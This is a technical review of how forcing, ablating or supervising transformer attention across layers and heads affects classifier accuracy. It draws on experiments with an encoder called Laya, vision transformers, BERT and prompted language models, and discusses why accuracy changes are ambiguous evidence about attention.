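The markers pick up the names mostly in a few layers just past the middle of the network. Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 removed most of the model's reliance on them and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

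Researchers often block several neighbouring layers at once as a precaution. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses windows of three to seven layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream. In Laya, blocking only layer 16 lowered the reliance on misleading names by 41.2 points, compared with 50.7 points for blocking layers 14 to 17. Blocking all 28 layers tests whether the model needs the direct route from name to marker at all.

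It doesn't with the original names, partly because the edit is narrow. On average across all heads and layers, about 8% of a marker's attention goes to its option's name and the colon after it. In a 100-token input with three options, blocking the names changes three of the 100 attention rows in each head, while all-head steering can change every row.

However, the edit is strong in at least one layer 16 head, where 74.8% of the markers' attention goes to the names. Blocking the names makes every other weight in those rows about four times as large. Accuracy still stayed high because the descriptions supply the same evidence.

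Khan and colleagues tested this by deleting the descriptions and leaving the names where they belonged. The model still got 83.8% of the 951 questions right. When they also blocked the names, accuracy fell to 61.5% if the block covered layers 14 to 17, and to 12.7%, which is worse than guessing, if it covered every layer. With the descriptions present, blocking the names in every layer had lowered accuracy on these questions only from 86.4% to 86.3%. So a narrow change in every layer can be harmless if the model can get the answer from another part of the input.

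The effects of names and descriptions don't simply add up. The score of the option with the misleading name minus that of the option with the right description had a median of −22.4 with the names blocked and 23.0 with the descriptions blocked in layers 14 to 17. If each source made a fixed contribution, the median with nothing blocked would be about 0.6. It was 12.2. Medians needn't add exactly, but this discrepancy is large, so it is risky to predict from a knockout what increasing attention to a name or description would do.

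Training can also hide a route without removing it. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Laya on data that included shuffled names, and it followed misleading names on only 11.2% of the 320 questions. Blocking the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 brought the rate back up to 55.9%. The names still reached the markers in the same layers, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

### What removing whole heads does

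Next, the researchers ablated each of Laya's 448 heads on its own and ranked the heads by how much this reduced the score advantage of misleading names. They then ablated the top-ranked heads together. The table gives accuracy with the original names, which was 90.3% before any ablation. The figures for random heads are averages over five sets.

| Heads removed | Top-ranked heads (%) | Random heads (%) |
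|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| 20 | 87.2 | 89.2 |
| 40 | 74.7 | 89.0 |
| 80 | 41.9 | 85.2 |

Removing the top 80 heads did far more damage than blocking attention to the names in every layer, and it was less effective against misleading names. On the two sets of options not used to rank the heads, the model still followed the misleading name on 29.4% of questions, compared with 1.9% when the markers could not attend to the names in any layer. Removing a head stops it from moving any information between positions, while blocking attention to the names stops only the transfer from the names to the markers.

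The ranking probably made this worse. A head that strengthens all the model's scores also widens the gap between two options, so it can rank highly even if it has nothing to do with names. Two of the top 20 heads are in the first layer, where their markers give almost no attention to names. Selecting heads by their effect on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that they are safe to change.

Khan and colleagues tested a simpler way to choose heads or layers, which is to look at where they attend. It worked much better for windows of layers than for individual heads. Across 13 windows of four layers each, the markers' attention to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. Across individual heads, the correlation between attention to names and the effect of removing the head was 0.01. The head with 74.8% of its attention on names isn't among the 20 most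 influential, and the second most influential head, in layer 15, has almost no attention on them.

These two correlations are less comparable than they look, because the researchers blocked only the attention from markers to names when they tested layers, but removed the entire output when they tested heads. A head may matter because it processes the name tokens before the markers attend to them, and the markers' attention in that head would not show this. The windows also overlap, so the correlation of 0.73 is based on fewer than 13 independent points. The result for heads is still a reason for caution about methods like that of Rong and colleagues, who steer the heads that already attend most to the designated tokens.

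### How far the Laya result extends

These results come from one architecture and four sets of options. A language model wrote the questions and labelled them in a second pass, though an independent model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels. The inputs average 101 tokens, so even Laya's local layers cover most of each input. Information may move through the model differently when inputs are longer.

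Khan and colleagues also wrote down predictions before running the experiments, and nine of the 12 they could score failed. They expected the markers to pick up names in layers 0 to 7, but blocking there changed the result by at most 0.6 points. They expected ten heads to account for at least half of the total effect, but the top ten accounted for 29%. These failures suggest that general knowledge of how encoders work is a poor guide to which layers to steer.

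The researchers only removed attention, which is the main limitation in applying their results to forced attention. Forcing the markers to attend to the names would take attention from the descriptions, so the closest result is the knockout of the descriptions. That knockout made the model rely more on misleading names (86.2%) while lowering ordinary accuracy by only two points. Forcing attention onto names in layers 14 to 17 might have a similar effect.

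### Early and late layers in image classifiers

Experiments on vision transformers showed a clearer division between early and late layers. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) prevented image patches from attending to each other in some layers of a trained model, so each patch could exchange information only with the class token. Doing this in the first layers reduced accuracy considerably, while doing it in the last layers had relatively little effect.

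They found a likely reason by comparing the vectors in different layers. The patch vectors changed only slightly in the later layers, while the class token's vector changed slowly at first and rapidly towards the end. The model seems to combine the patches with each other first, then collect the result in the class token. Forcing every patch to attend to a few designated patches would also leave little attention for the others, so it would probably do the most harm in the early layers.

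When Bhojanapalli and colleagues allowed patches in a trained image classifier to attend only to nearby patches, accuracy declined gradually as they narrowed the range. Blocking the same number of patch pairs at random usually reduced accuracy much more. The classifier can therefore lose many connections between patches, but its accuracy depends on which ones remain.

In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) suspected that including the class token from the first layer makes the same weights do two conflicting jobs, organising attention between patches and summarising the image. So they trained versions of a 12-layer classifier in which the class token enters later.

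| Class token enters at layer | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (the usual design) | 79.9 |
| 2, 4 or 8 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 80.5 |
| 11 | 80.3 |
| never (average of all patches instead) | 80.3 |

Inserting the class token two layers before the output gave the best result, but the gain was only 0.6 points. Keeping the token out of the first eight layers made almost no difference, which doesn't fully fit the explanation that it disturbs attention between patches. These results are better evidence that the class token needs only a couple of layers to collect the information used for classification.

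Touvron and colleagues then built a model whose final layers update only the class token and leave the patches unchanged. With 12 layers in total, accuracy was 80.6% with one such layer, 80.3% with two and 79.6% with three. So the patches can stop exchanging information one or two layers before the end without loss, at least if the model is trained that way. In example images from a smaller model with two of these layers, attention in the first was mainly on the main object, and attention in the second was more on its surroundings. Forcing attention onto the object in both layers would remove whatever the second contributes.

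### Label words in prompted language models

A prompted language model has no class token, but some ordinary words can serve a similar purpose. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on four classification tasks. Each prompt contained one example per class, each followed by its label, and then the text to classify. In a sentiment task, the label words might be "Positive" and "Negative".

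In one experiment, label words were prevented from attending to anything before them, so they could no longer gather information from the examples. This changed the models' outputs strongly when done in the first five layers, but hardly at all in the last five. Isolating random other words also had little effect. The experiment measured agreement with the unedited model, not accuracy, so an output that switched from wrong to right would also count as a change.

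In later layers, the information moves on to the last token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested how well that token's attention to each label word predicts the model's choice. In the deep layers, the score approached 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also replaced the examples with saved vectors from the label words, which made the models 1.8 times as fast and lowered performance only slightly. Those vectors evidently held most of what the models used from the examples.

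An experimenter might well force attention onto the most informative words in the examples. In the early layers, this could help the label words gather information, but in the late layers it would draw the last token's attention away from the label words, which by then hold that information.

Wang and colleagues also used the label words to improve accuracy. For each label word $i$, they multiplied the attention weight in each head and layer by a learned factor:

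$$\hat A(q, p_i) = e^{\beta_i}\, A(q, p_i)$$

Here $q$ is the last token and $p_i$ is the position of the label word. Training the values of $\beta_i$ on four extra examples per class, with the model unchanged, raised accuracy by 16.7% on average compared with ordinary prompting. Steering attention in many layers this way clearly helped classification. But because each class has its own multiplier, the gain may come largely from correcting the model's preference for certain labels, much as an intercept does in logistic regression.

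In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested four newer language models, each with about seven billion parameters. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of all tokens before the current one with random vectors of the same length, then let the model continue. The tasks were text generation, but some answers were as short as a class label.

When the models had to name a country's capital, replacing the vectors in the early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance, but replacing them in the top 30% of layers made no difference. In another test, the researchers asked for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector for "Italy" with one for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement came at any layer up to a certain point, but still answered "Rome" when it came in the top third, since the last token's vector already contained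 the information needed for the answer.

This did not hold for every task. On SQuAD's questions about passages, even the milder change of freezing the earlier tokens' vectors left Mistral-7B's performance normal only when made in the last two of its 32 layers. In simple arithmetic, random vectors were harmless only in the top tenth of the layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. Ben Artzy and Schwartz suggest that arithmetic needs attention throughout because every token is critical to the answer. How late an experimenter can safely redirect attention therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

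### Why a late position is no longer its original token

The "Italy" experiment shows that a word's information can leave its original position. Khan and colleagues traced this more closely in Laya. They ran the model once with the original names and once with the names moved, which reduced the right answer's lead over the other options. They then copied vectors from the first run into the second at a single layer. The table shows how much of the lost lead this restored, for the two sets of options they used to rank the heads.

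| Vectors copied | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 93% | 90% | 56% | 17% | 0% |
| Markers | 4% | 41% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

Correcting the names fixes the answer up to about layer 15 but no longer does so by layer 24. By then, the names have already affected the markers. More attention to a name token in later layers would still change the marker's vector, but the model normally makes little use of the name there.

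When Khan and colleagues prevented the option markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers, accuracy stayed at 90.3%. The model can't classify a text without using it, so information from the text must have reached the markers indirectly. Khan and colleagues think that the option names and descriptions first take it up and then pass it on. If so, the vector at the position of "billing" in layer 14 probably holds some indication of how well the text fits that option, as well as the word itself. The two extra layers after the encoder are another possible route.

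The same happens in image classifiers. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* that by the final layer, a patch's vector contains information from many other patches. In an example image from DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the class token's attention was noisy in the early layers, focused on the animal in the middle layers and shifted towards the background in the last ones. A background patch's vector may by then contain information about the animal, so late attention to it does not necessarily mean that the background itself matters.

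A method called attention rollout gives a rough estimate of this mixing. It averages the attention matrices of each layer's heads to get $\bar A_\ell$, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the content that each token keeps, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tilde A_L\,\tilde A_{L-1}\cdots\tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar A_\ell + I\right)$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of token $j$'s original content is at position $i$. If a token doesn't attend to itself, it keeps half of its content in each layer. After six layers, only $(1/2)^6 \approx 1.6\%$ is left, apart from any that returns from other positions.

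That probably exaggerates the mixing, because it assumes that attention adds as much as the token already holds. In one 36-layer model, Touvron and colleagues found that the output added at each step was on average about 20% as long as the vector it was added to. At that ratio, a token would keep about $1/1.2$ of its content per layer, or 11% after 12 layers. Both estimates are crude because they ignore the feed-forward networks and the contents of the value vectors, but by either estimate, most of a late vector comes from outside the original token.

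Im and colleagues used rollout to choose which patches to send to a larger classifier. In DeiT-Tiny, rollout over only layers 7 to 12 identified useful patches better than rollout over all 12 layers or attention from the last layer alone. They also cite earlier work in which rollout over all layers located the main object well, but the patches it picked gave lower accuracy than those picked by last-layer attention, except when very few patches were kept. The patches a person would choose are therefore not always the ones a classifier needs.

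Forcing attention onto the same positions in every layer therefore has different effects at different depths. In an early layer, it can keep words from combining, as in the "not good" example. In a late layer, the readout token may already have collected the evidence. The most promising layers to target would be the few in between, where the readout token collects it. In Laya, an experimenter could test this by raising the markers' attention to the descriptions only in layers 14 to 17, and then in all 28.

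## Whether training with directed attention avoids the loss

Unlike steering, attention supervision lets the whole network adapt to the altered attention. It usually raised accuracy slightly or left it unchanged, but most studies supervised only a few heads or a single layer. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) also trained every head in every layer as a comparison. One of their three models scored almost ten points lower this way than when they trained only selected heads.

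### How strongly the loss pulls

Suppose that in one head, [CLS] gives the mass $p$ to $n$ rationale tokens and the remainder to $r$ other tokens, evenly within each group. With the squared-error loss and even target $d_i$ that Stacey and colleagues used, the head's loss is

$$\sum_i (a_i - d_i)^2 = (1-p)^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

In the swimming-dog example, with $n=4$ and $r=12$, this is $(1-p)^2/3$. A head that spreads its attention evenly has $p=0.25$ and a loss of 0.19. Raising $p$ to 0.75 lowers the loss to 0.02, so moving the last quarter of the attention can lower it by only another 0.02. By comparison, the classification loss rises by 0.12 if the model's probability for the right class drops from 90% to 80%. A head that needs some attention for other words can therefore keep it with little added loss, whereas a steering rule removes it even when the head needs it.

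### Three heads in the last layer

Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They first supervised each head of the last layer separately, then tried supervising the best 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 heads. Supervising three heads worked best. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over 25 training runs. For the last column, they shuffled the target within each sentence, so the model learned to attend to arbitrary words.

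| Test set | No supervision | Rationales | Shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI, average of two sets | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | not reported |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | not reported |

SNLI-hard contains the pairs that a model gets wrong when given only the second sentence, and HANS contains pairs on which simple grammatical shortcuts fail. The gain on SNLI was four more correct answers per 1,000, but only one more with the stronger DeBERTa.

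The shuffled targets did worse than no attention supervision, so the gain depends on which words the model learns to attend to and isn't a side effect of the extra loss. But the harm was also small. A model that learned to direct part of its last layer's attention to the wrong words lost 0.3 points on SNLI and about one on MNLI. Training can apparently compensate for most of the effect of a bad target, at least when the other layers and most of the heads in the last layer are unsupervised.

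Supervising all 12 heads in the last layer also beat no supervision, though by less than supervising three. Stacey and colleagues suggest that training every head toward the same target interferes with the heads' different functions. They also tried an older method that supervises only the average attention of all the heads, so individual heads can still differ. It scored 89.99% on SNLI and 73.27% on MNLI, and the MNLI score was almost identical to that of the three-head version.

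They chose the last layer because supervising it worked better than supervising earlier ones, but they give no accuracies for the earlier layers. Supervising the last layer also changed the layer below, where the share of [CLS] attention on the first sentence and its separator rose from 31.1% to 54.8% with three supervised heads and to 54.2% with twelve. The effects of supervising one layer are therefore less local than those of steering it, because training can also change the layers that feed into it.

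The unsupervised model attended mostly to the second sentence, and training with rationales shifted more of its attention to the first. This shift probably explains much of the improvement on SNLI-hard, so a classifier without such a bias might gain less.

Supervision also took attention away from punctuation, which can serve as an attention sink. Punctuation received 14.2% of the attention in the unsupervised model, 7.7% with three supervised heads and 0.9% with twelve. Twelve supervised heads may do worse than three because they can no longer stay idle, but Stacey and colleagues did not test this.

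### A stronger pull on hate-speech classifiers

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned BERT-base on 20,148 English posts labelled normal, offensive or hateful. They supervised the [CLS] attention of a single head, in layer 8 counted from zero. Their target $r_i$ is 1 for every rationale word and 0 for every other word. No head can reach it if there are several rationale words, because its attention must add up to 1. Written out, the two squared errors are

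$$\sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 - 2p + n, \qquad \sum_i (a_i - d_i)^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 - \frac{2p}{n} + \frac{1}{n}$$

Both losses are smallest when the head divides all its attention evenly among the rationale words, but the first rewards attention mass $n$ times as strongly. Eilertsen and colleagues then divide it by the number of tokens and multiply it by a weight $\alpha$, usually 10. For the swimming-dog sentences, moving a head from attending evenly to all tokens to the best pattern would lower this loss by 0.82 with $\alpha = 10$, compared with 0.19 for the loss that Stacey and colleagues used. With $\alpha = 100$, the reduction would be more than 40 times as large as with Stacey and colleagues' loss.

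The table shows the results for several weights. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. Overlap is another F1 score, in which the model's highlighted words count as a match if they overlap enough with the annotators'.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 | Overlap with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no supervision) | 68.4 | 0.671 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 67.4 | 0.669 | 0.477 |
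| 1 | 68.9 | 0.685 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 69.5 | 0.683 | 0.537 |
| 100 | 70.0 | 0.694 | 0.572 |

Even the strongest supervision did not lower accuracy. Supervision may not have improved accuracy either, since the scores go up and down irregularly, and macro F1 at $\alpha=10$ had a standard deviation of 0.010 between training runs. On 7,000 Portuguese posts, F1 was 0.903 without supervision, peaked at 0.923 with $\alpha = 0.2$ and fell to 0.905 with $\alpha = 100$.

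One Portuguese result does suggest harm. Among posts that mention social groups, the classifier became worse at telling hateful posts from ordinary ones as the supervision got stronger. The area under the curve, where 1 means perfect separation, fell from about 0.92 at $\alpha=0.05$ to 0.87 at $\alpha=20$. It hardly changed on the English posts, so the drop may be specific to the smaller Portuguese dataset.

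Eilertsen and colleagues also compared layers 6 to 11, supervising the average attention of all the heads in one layer at a time. Macro F1 ranged from 0.671 for layer 9 to 0.687 for layer 8. Supervising each head of layer 8 separately gave a similar range, from 0.665 to 0.685. They conclude that their method works almost equally well whichever of these layers or heads is supervised.

They supervised only one layer at a time and did not test layers 0 to 5. Another explanation is that the network can work around any one supervised layer. The experiments on deceptive attention showed that a trained classifier can use words it gives little attention, and here the training left most of the attention pattern unsupervised.

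The explanations matched the annotators' rationales much better, with an overlap of 0.539 in the main comparison, against 0.130 for ordinary BERT and 0.222 for the best earlier model. About 94% of the words the supervised head highlighted were in the rationales, though it found only 58% of the rationale words. But on a measure that considers every possible cut-off for highlighting, the supervised head scored 0.753, slightly below the 0.778 of ordinary BERT's attention. Part of the improvement in overlap may therefore come from how sharply the supervised head separates its chosen words from the rest.

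Supervision did not make the highlighted words more important to the prediction. Removing them lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for the words that ordinary BERT highlighted. In one hateful post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, supervision moved attention onto the comparison and raised the predicted probability of hate speech from 7% to 39%, but the model still classified the post as offensive rather than as hate speech.

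### Different targets for different heads

If supervising every head does harm because it makes them all do the same job, giving each head its own target should help. Wang, Hansen and colleagues (2020) tested a strict version of this in *Multi-Head Self-Attention with Role-Guided Masks*. They trained small transformers from scratch and set the attention logits of all but the permitted tokens to minus infinity. In every layer, one head could attend only to rare words, one only to separators and punctuation, one only to neighbouring words, and two only to words linked by grammatical relations. Each layer also had one or three unrestricted heads.

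On six classification tasks, these models were 0.6 to 2.4 points more accurate than an ordinary transformer. The largest relative gain was 2.96%, from 77.7% to 80.0% on film reviews. Some of the datasets are small. For example, the 1.8-point gain on classifying questions is a difference of nine test questions out of 500.

The rare-word head is the most relevant here because rare words are often informative. At every position in every layer, it could attend only to the rarest tenth of the tokens, which is more extreme than PASTA's steering. Removing this restriction lowered average accuracy, as did removing any of the other four. So forcing attention onto chosen words in every layer can help a classifier trained that way from the start, provided that only one head per layer is restricted to those words and the others do something else.

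In *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020) supervised half or all of the heads in every layer while pre-training RoBERTa. Their loss covered every row of the attention matrix. In each layer, they guided one head towards the next token, one towards the previous token, and the other supervised heads towards the first token. They gradually reduced the weight of this loss to zero during training.

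A 12-layer English model had a loss of 2.47 on predicting hidden words without guidance, 2.29 with half of its heads guided and 2.31 with all of them guided. Guiding every head therefore did no visible harm. But if each layer has 12 heads, as in the standard model of this size, ten of them were guided toward the first token. That token often acts as an attention sink, so the guidance mostly encouraged heads to contribute little rather than making them all attend to the same informative words.

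Guidance removed some abilities of individual heads. The best head for linking a word such as "her" to the person it referred to was right 68% of the time in the unguided model, but only 21% when every head was guided. The guided model still predicted hidden words better than the unguided one, so it must have obtained this information in some other way or worked without it.

The researchers report classification results only for models with half of the heads guided. In the 12-layer model, scores on four English test sets rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points. On one of two translation datasets, guiding just two heads per encoder layer lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 26.24 to 23.34. They suggest that translation may need other attention patterns.

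Another approach is to reward heads for attending to different places without choosing the tokens in advance. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Paying More Attention to Self-attention*, did this while fine-tuning BERT. One of their two losses separates the heads' patterns from each other. The other works on a matrix $M$ with one row per head, which records how much attention each token receives:

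$$L = \lVert M^\top M - I \rVert_F^2$$

This loss is small when the columns for different tokens are uncorrelated across heads. Applying both losses to every layer raised accuracy on MedNLI, a set of medical inference problems, from 76.02% to 77.22%.

They also applied the losses to single layers. The first loss raised accuracy to 77.36% in layer 7 but lowered it by 0.63 points in layer 5. The second loss raised it to 77.43% in layer 9 but lowered it to 75.81% in layer 11. Using both losses in layer 6 alone raised accuracy to about 77.8%, higher than guiding every layer did. Picking the best of many single-layer results favors single layers, and the small drops could be due to chance. Still, guiding all the layers at once clearly doesn't produce the sum of the gains from guiding them separately.

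For comparison, they guided BERT's attention towards fixed token types during fine-tuning. Guiding it towards the previous token raised MedNLI accuracy to 77.07%, guiding it towards the first token changed nothing, and guiding it towards separators lowered accuracy to 75.67%. Guiding it towards separators also lowered a ranking score for matching health news to research papers from 73.18 to 70.97. On the much larger MultiNLI dataset, all of these targets helped by about 0.4 points. So some targets can still do harm when the model is trained with them, and a smaller dataset may give the model less opportunity to adapt.

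### Training every head in every layer

Cho and colleagues trained prompted language models to classify texts. Each prompt contained four labelled examples followed by the text to classify, and the designated tokens were the labels that matched the right answer. Where $a_i$ is the attention from the last token of the prompt to label token $i$, the loss for one head is

$$L = A\sum_{i \in \text{wrong}} a_i + B\sum_{i \in \text{right}} (1 - a_i)$$

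The first term penalises attention to wrong labels, and the second rewards attention to right ones. Training updated only the query and key matrices. It could change them in every layer, but the loss normally applied only to heads that already attended strongly to the label tokens. In a 100-token prompt with four examples, this meant heads with at least about 46% of their attention on the label tokens.

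With 512 training examples per dataset, average accuracy on eight classification datasets rose in all nine models. It went from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 75.3% to 79.6% in Qwen2.5 32B.

These gains overstate the benefit of directing attention. The designated tokens depend on the right answer, so the model also learns from the training loss which class each text belongs to. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers did better than training with directed attention, sometimes only slightly, in all four models where Cho and colleagues compared them. In Qwen2.5 32B, for example, it reached 82.1% against 79.6%.

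Their comparison of versions of the training loss is more informative because every version used the same answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with $A$ and $B$ fixed during training.

| Model | Untrained | Selected heads | Every head | Selected heads, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 67.55 | 76.86 | 75.57 | 72.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.60 | 80.07 | 70.39 | 63.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 72.61 | 73.35 | 73.51 | 72.71 |

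All three models did better with every head trained than with no training. Two of them did about as well as when only selected heads were trained, but Llama 3 scored almost ten points lower. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that the task still needs heads with other functions, which is also the PASTA paper's argument for steering only some heads.

The last column comes closest to simply pulling attention towards chosen tokens, because it rewards attention to the right labels without penalising attention to the wrong ones. This training left Llama 3 less accurate than no training. Cho and colleagues found that the reward pushes more heads over the threshold at which the loss applies, so the number of heads focused on labels keeps growing. Too much concentration can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because using only the penalty, which reduces the number of such heads, did even worse in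 Llama 3 (58.79%) and Falcon3 (56.47%). Their full method therefore adjusts $A$ during training to keep the number of selected heads steady.

The full method changed attention mainly in the middle layers of Llama 3, where attention shifted from the first token and ordinary words to the correct labels. Attention in the early and late layers changed little, so the method's success is not evidence that every layer benefits from attending to the designated tokens.

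Training can also teach a model when to ignore the designated tokens. Cho and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to sort questions into six types and tested it on prompts in which none of the four examples had the right label. After training, its accuracy on these prompts rose from 13.5% to 68.7%, and its attention to the misleading labels almost disappeared. A steering rule with a fixed set of designated tokens would have kept emphasising those labels.

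These studies mostly avoided the harm by leaving much of the network unconstrained. The results with shuffled rationales and with very strong supervision of one head suggest that a limited change to attention is quite safe when the model is trained with it. Llama 3's ten-point deficit suggests that the choice of heads still matters even with training. Even that experiment supervised only the last token's attention, so the other tokens could still combine with each other. None of these studies trained a classifier to attend to the same informative words from every position in every layer, which is where the "not good" example suggests the harm would be greatest.

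Another drawback of training is that it changes the model for every later input, while an experimenter can switch steering off. Cho and colleagues found that training four models lowered their accuracy on other datasets by 1.7 to 10.3 points, although ordinary fine-tuning lowered it more. Stacey and colleagues' supervised BERT, by contrast, improved on MNLI without training on it. One likely reason is that they compared it with a BERT already fine-tuned on SNLI, whereas Cho and colleagues started from general-purpose models, which had more accuracy on other datasets to lose.

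## What a change in accuracy proves about attention

A drop in accuracy after an experimenter forces attention onto chosen tokens does not prove that the model needed its original attention pattern, because forced attention can put later layers into states that did not occur in training. Accuracy can also hold steady even when attention matters, since a classifier that loses one route to the evidence may still get it through another.

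### Why a fall may come from unfamiliar states

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing part of a model's computation can do harm. Deletion removes information that the model needed, while spoofing inserts information that misleads the later layers. Suppose one head in a sentiment classifier detects negations and attends to a separator when there are none. It then normally adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If an experimenter forces its attention onto "good", it adds something, and later layers may process the sentence as if it contained a negation. Accuracy could then fall even if the model would have done fine without that head.

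To separate the two effects, Li and Janson look for the constant output that does the least harm. Let $g(a)$ be the average error, relative to the model's own original predictions, when a component always outputs $a$. For any replacement $A$ that doesn't depend on the input,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A\left[g(A)\right] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

because an average can't be lower than the minimum. All such replacements delete everything the component knew about the input, so the excess $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$ must come from spoofing.

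They measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero. So almost nine tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical component did not come from losing the information it supplied.

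The same reasoning applies to Guan and colleagues' experiment on BERT, where flattening the vertical heads lowered accuracy by about 28 points more than removing them did. Removal already deletes everything those heads contributed, so the extra loss must come from what flattening added.

An edit can produce an unfamiliar state even if every part of that state is familiar. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example in which a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. If an experimenter combines the horizontal coordinate of the state $(r, 0)$ with the vertical coordinate of $(0, r)$, the result $(r, r)$ is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Forced attention could have a similar effect. Each head still outputs an average of value vectors from the text, but heads that rarely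 respond together now all do so at once.

Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common ways of editing a model's internal states, though they didn't test attention steering. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. It can mislead when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave idle, and it may then produce the output the experimenter hoped for. A *rise* in accuracy after forcing is therefore ambiguous too. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. The paper adds idle pathways to a pretrained model so that methods for detecting them can be tested against a known answer.

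An experimenter can partly trace where a drop in accuracy arises. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a two-pass method for removing a head. The first pass saves all of the model's attention patterns, and the second removes the head while keeping the saved patterns fixed. Later heads receive altered content but still attend where they did before. An experimenter who forces attention could similarly fix the patterns of all later layers to those saved from a run without forcing. If accuracy recovered, the drop would have come from later heads attending to the wrong tokens.

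### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

Besides replacing a head's output with zero or with its average, researchers sometimes replace it with the head's output on another input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the last two methods remove only what varies between inputs. For the median component, the last column of the table gives the harm done by Li and Janson's best constant as a share of the harm done by each replacement.

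| Replacement | What the model loses | What may mislead later layers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | everything the head added | the absence of a constant they rely on | 11.1 |
| Average | what varies between inputs | a blend that matches no real input | 33.0 |
| Output on another input | what varies between inputs | specific information about the wrong input | 17.7 |

Zeroing a head can make it look important even if its output is the same for every input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers would depend on that number, though it contains no information about the input. Zeroing can also make too many components look necessary. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a reduced model needed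 more components to keep its performance when the outputs of the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their averages.

Averaging can also fail to show which heads matter more. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), averaging a set of heads linked to reasoning lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, and averaging a comparison set did the same, so this test alone would suggest that the two sets matter equally. The study relies on zeroing instead, but takes a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

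The choice between zeros and averages doesn't always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on a set of maths problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with averages, compared with about 6 when five random heads were removed. The two methods may agree here because the researchers selected heads with large effects. For a typical head, whose real contribution is small, spoofing can make up most of the measured harm.

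### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

Stable accuracy is often weak evidence that the original attention was unimportant, because models are redundant. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of experiments on attention heads, describes two heads that do the same job. Removing either has little effect, so each seems unimportant, but removing both has a large effect. Later components can also compensate for a missing head. This is one reason why finding other attention weights that gave the same prediction could not settle the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions.

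Accuracy can also stay the same because the altered weights never had much influence. Through one head, token $j$ contributes the vector $A_{ij}\,v_j W_O$ to position $i$, where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. A token with weight 0.6 and a transformed value $v_j W_O$ of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with weight 0.1 and a transformed value of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2, more than three times as long. Similarly, in Laya, how much a head attended to the names was almost no use for predicting the effect of removing that head.

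The residual connection also changes the balance, because it carries each token's own vector forward. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compared this vector's contribution with that of the context and found that the context's share after the attention step was well below half. After the first layer, however, a token's own vector already contains information from other tokens, so this result doesn't mean that context matters little.

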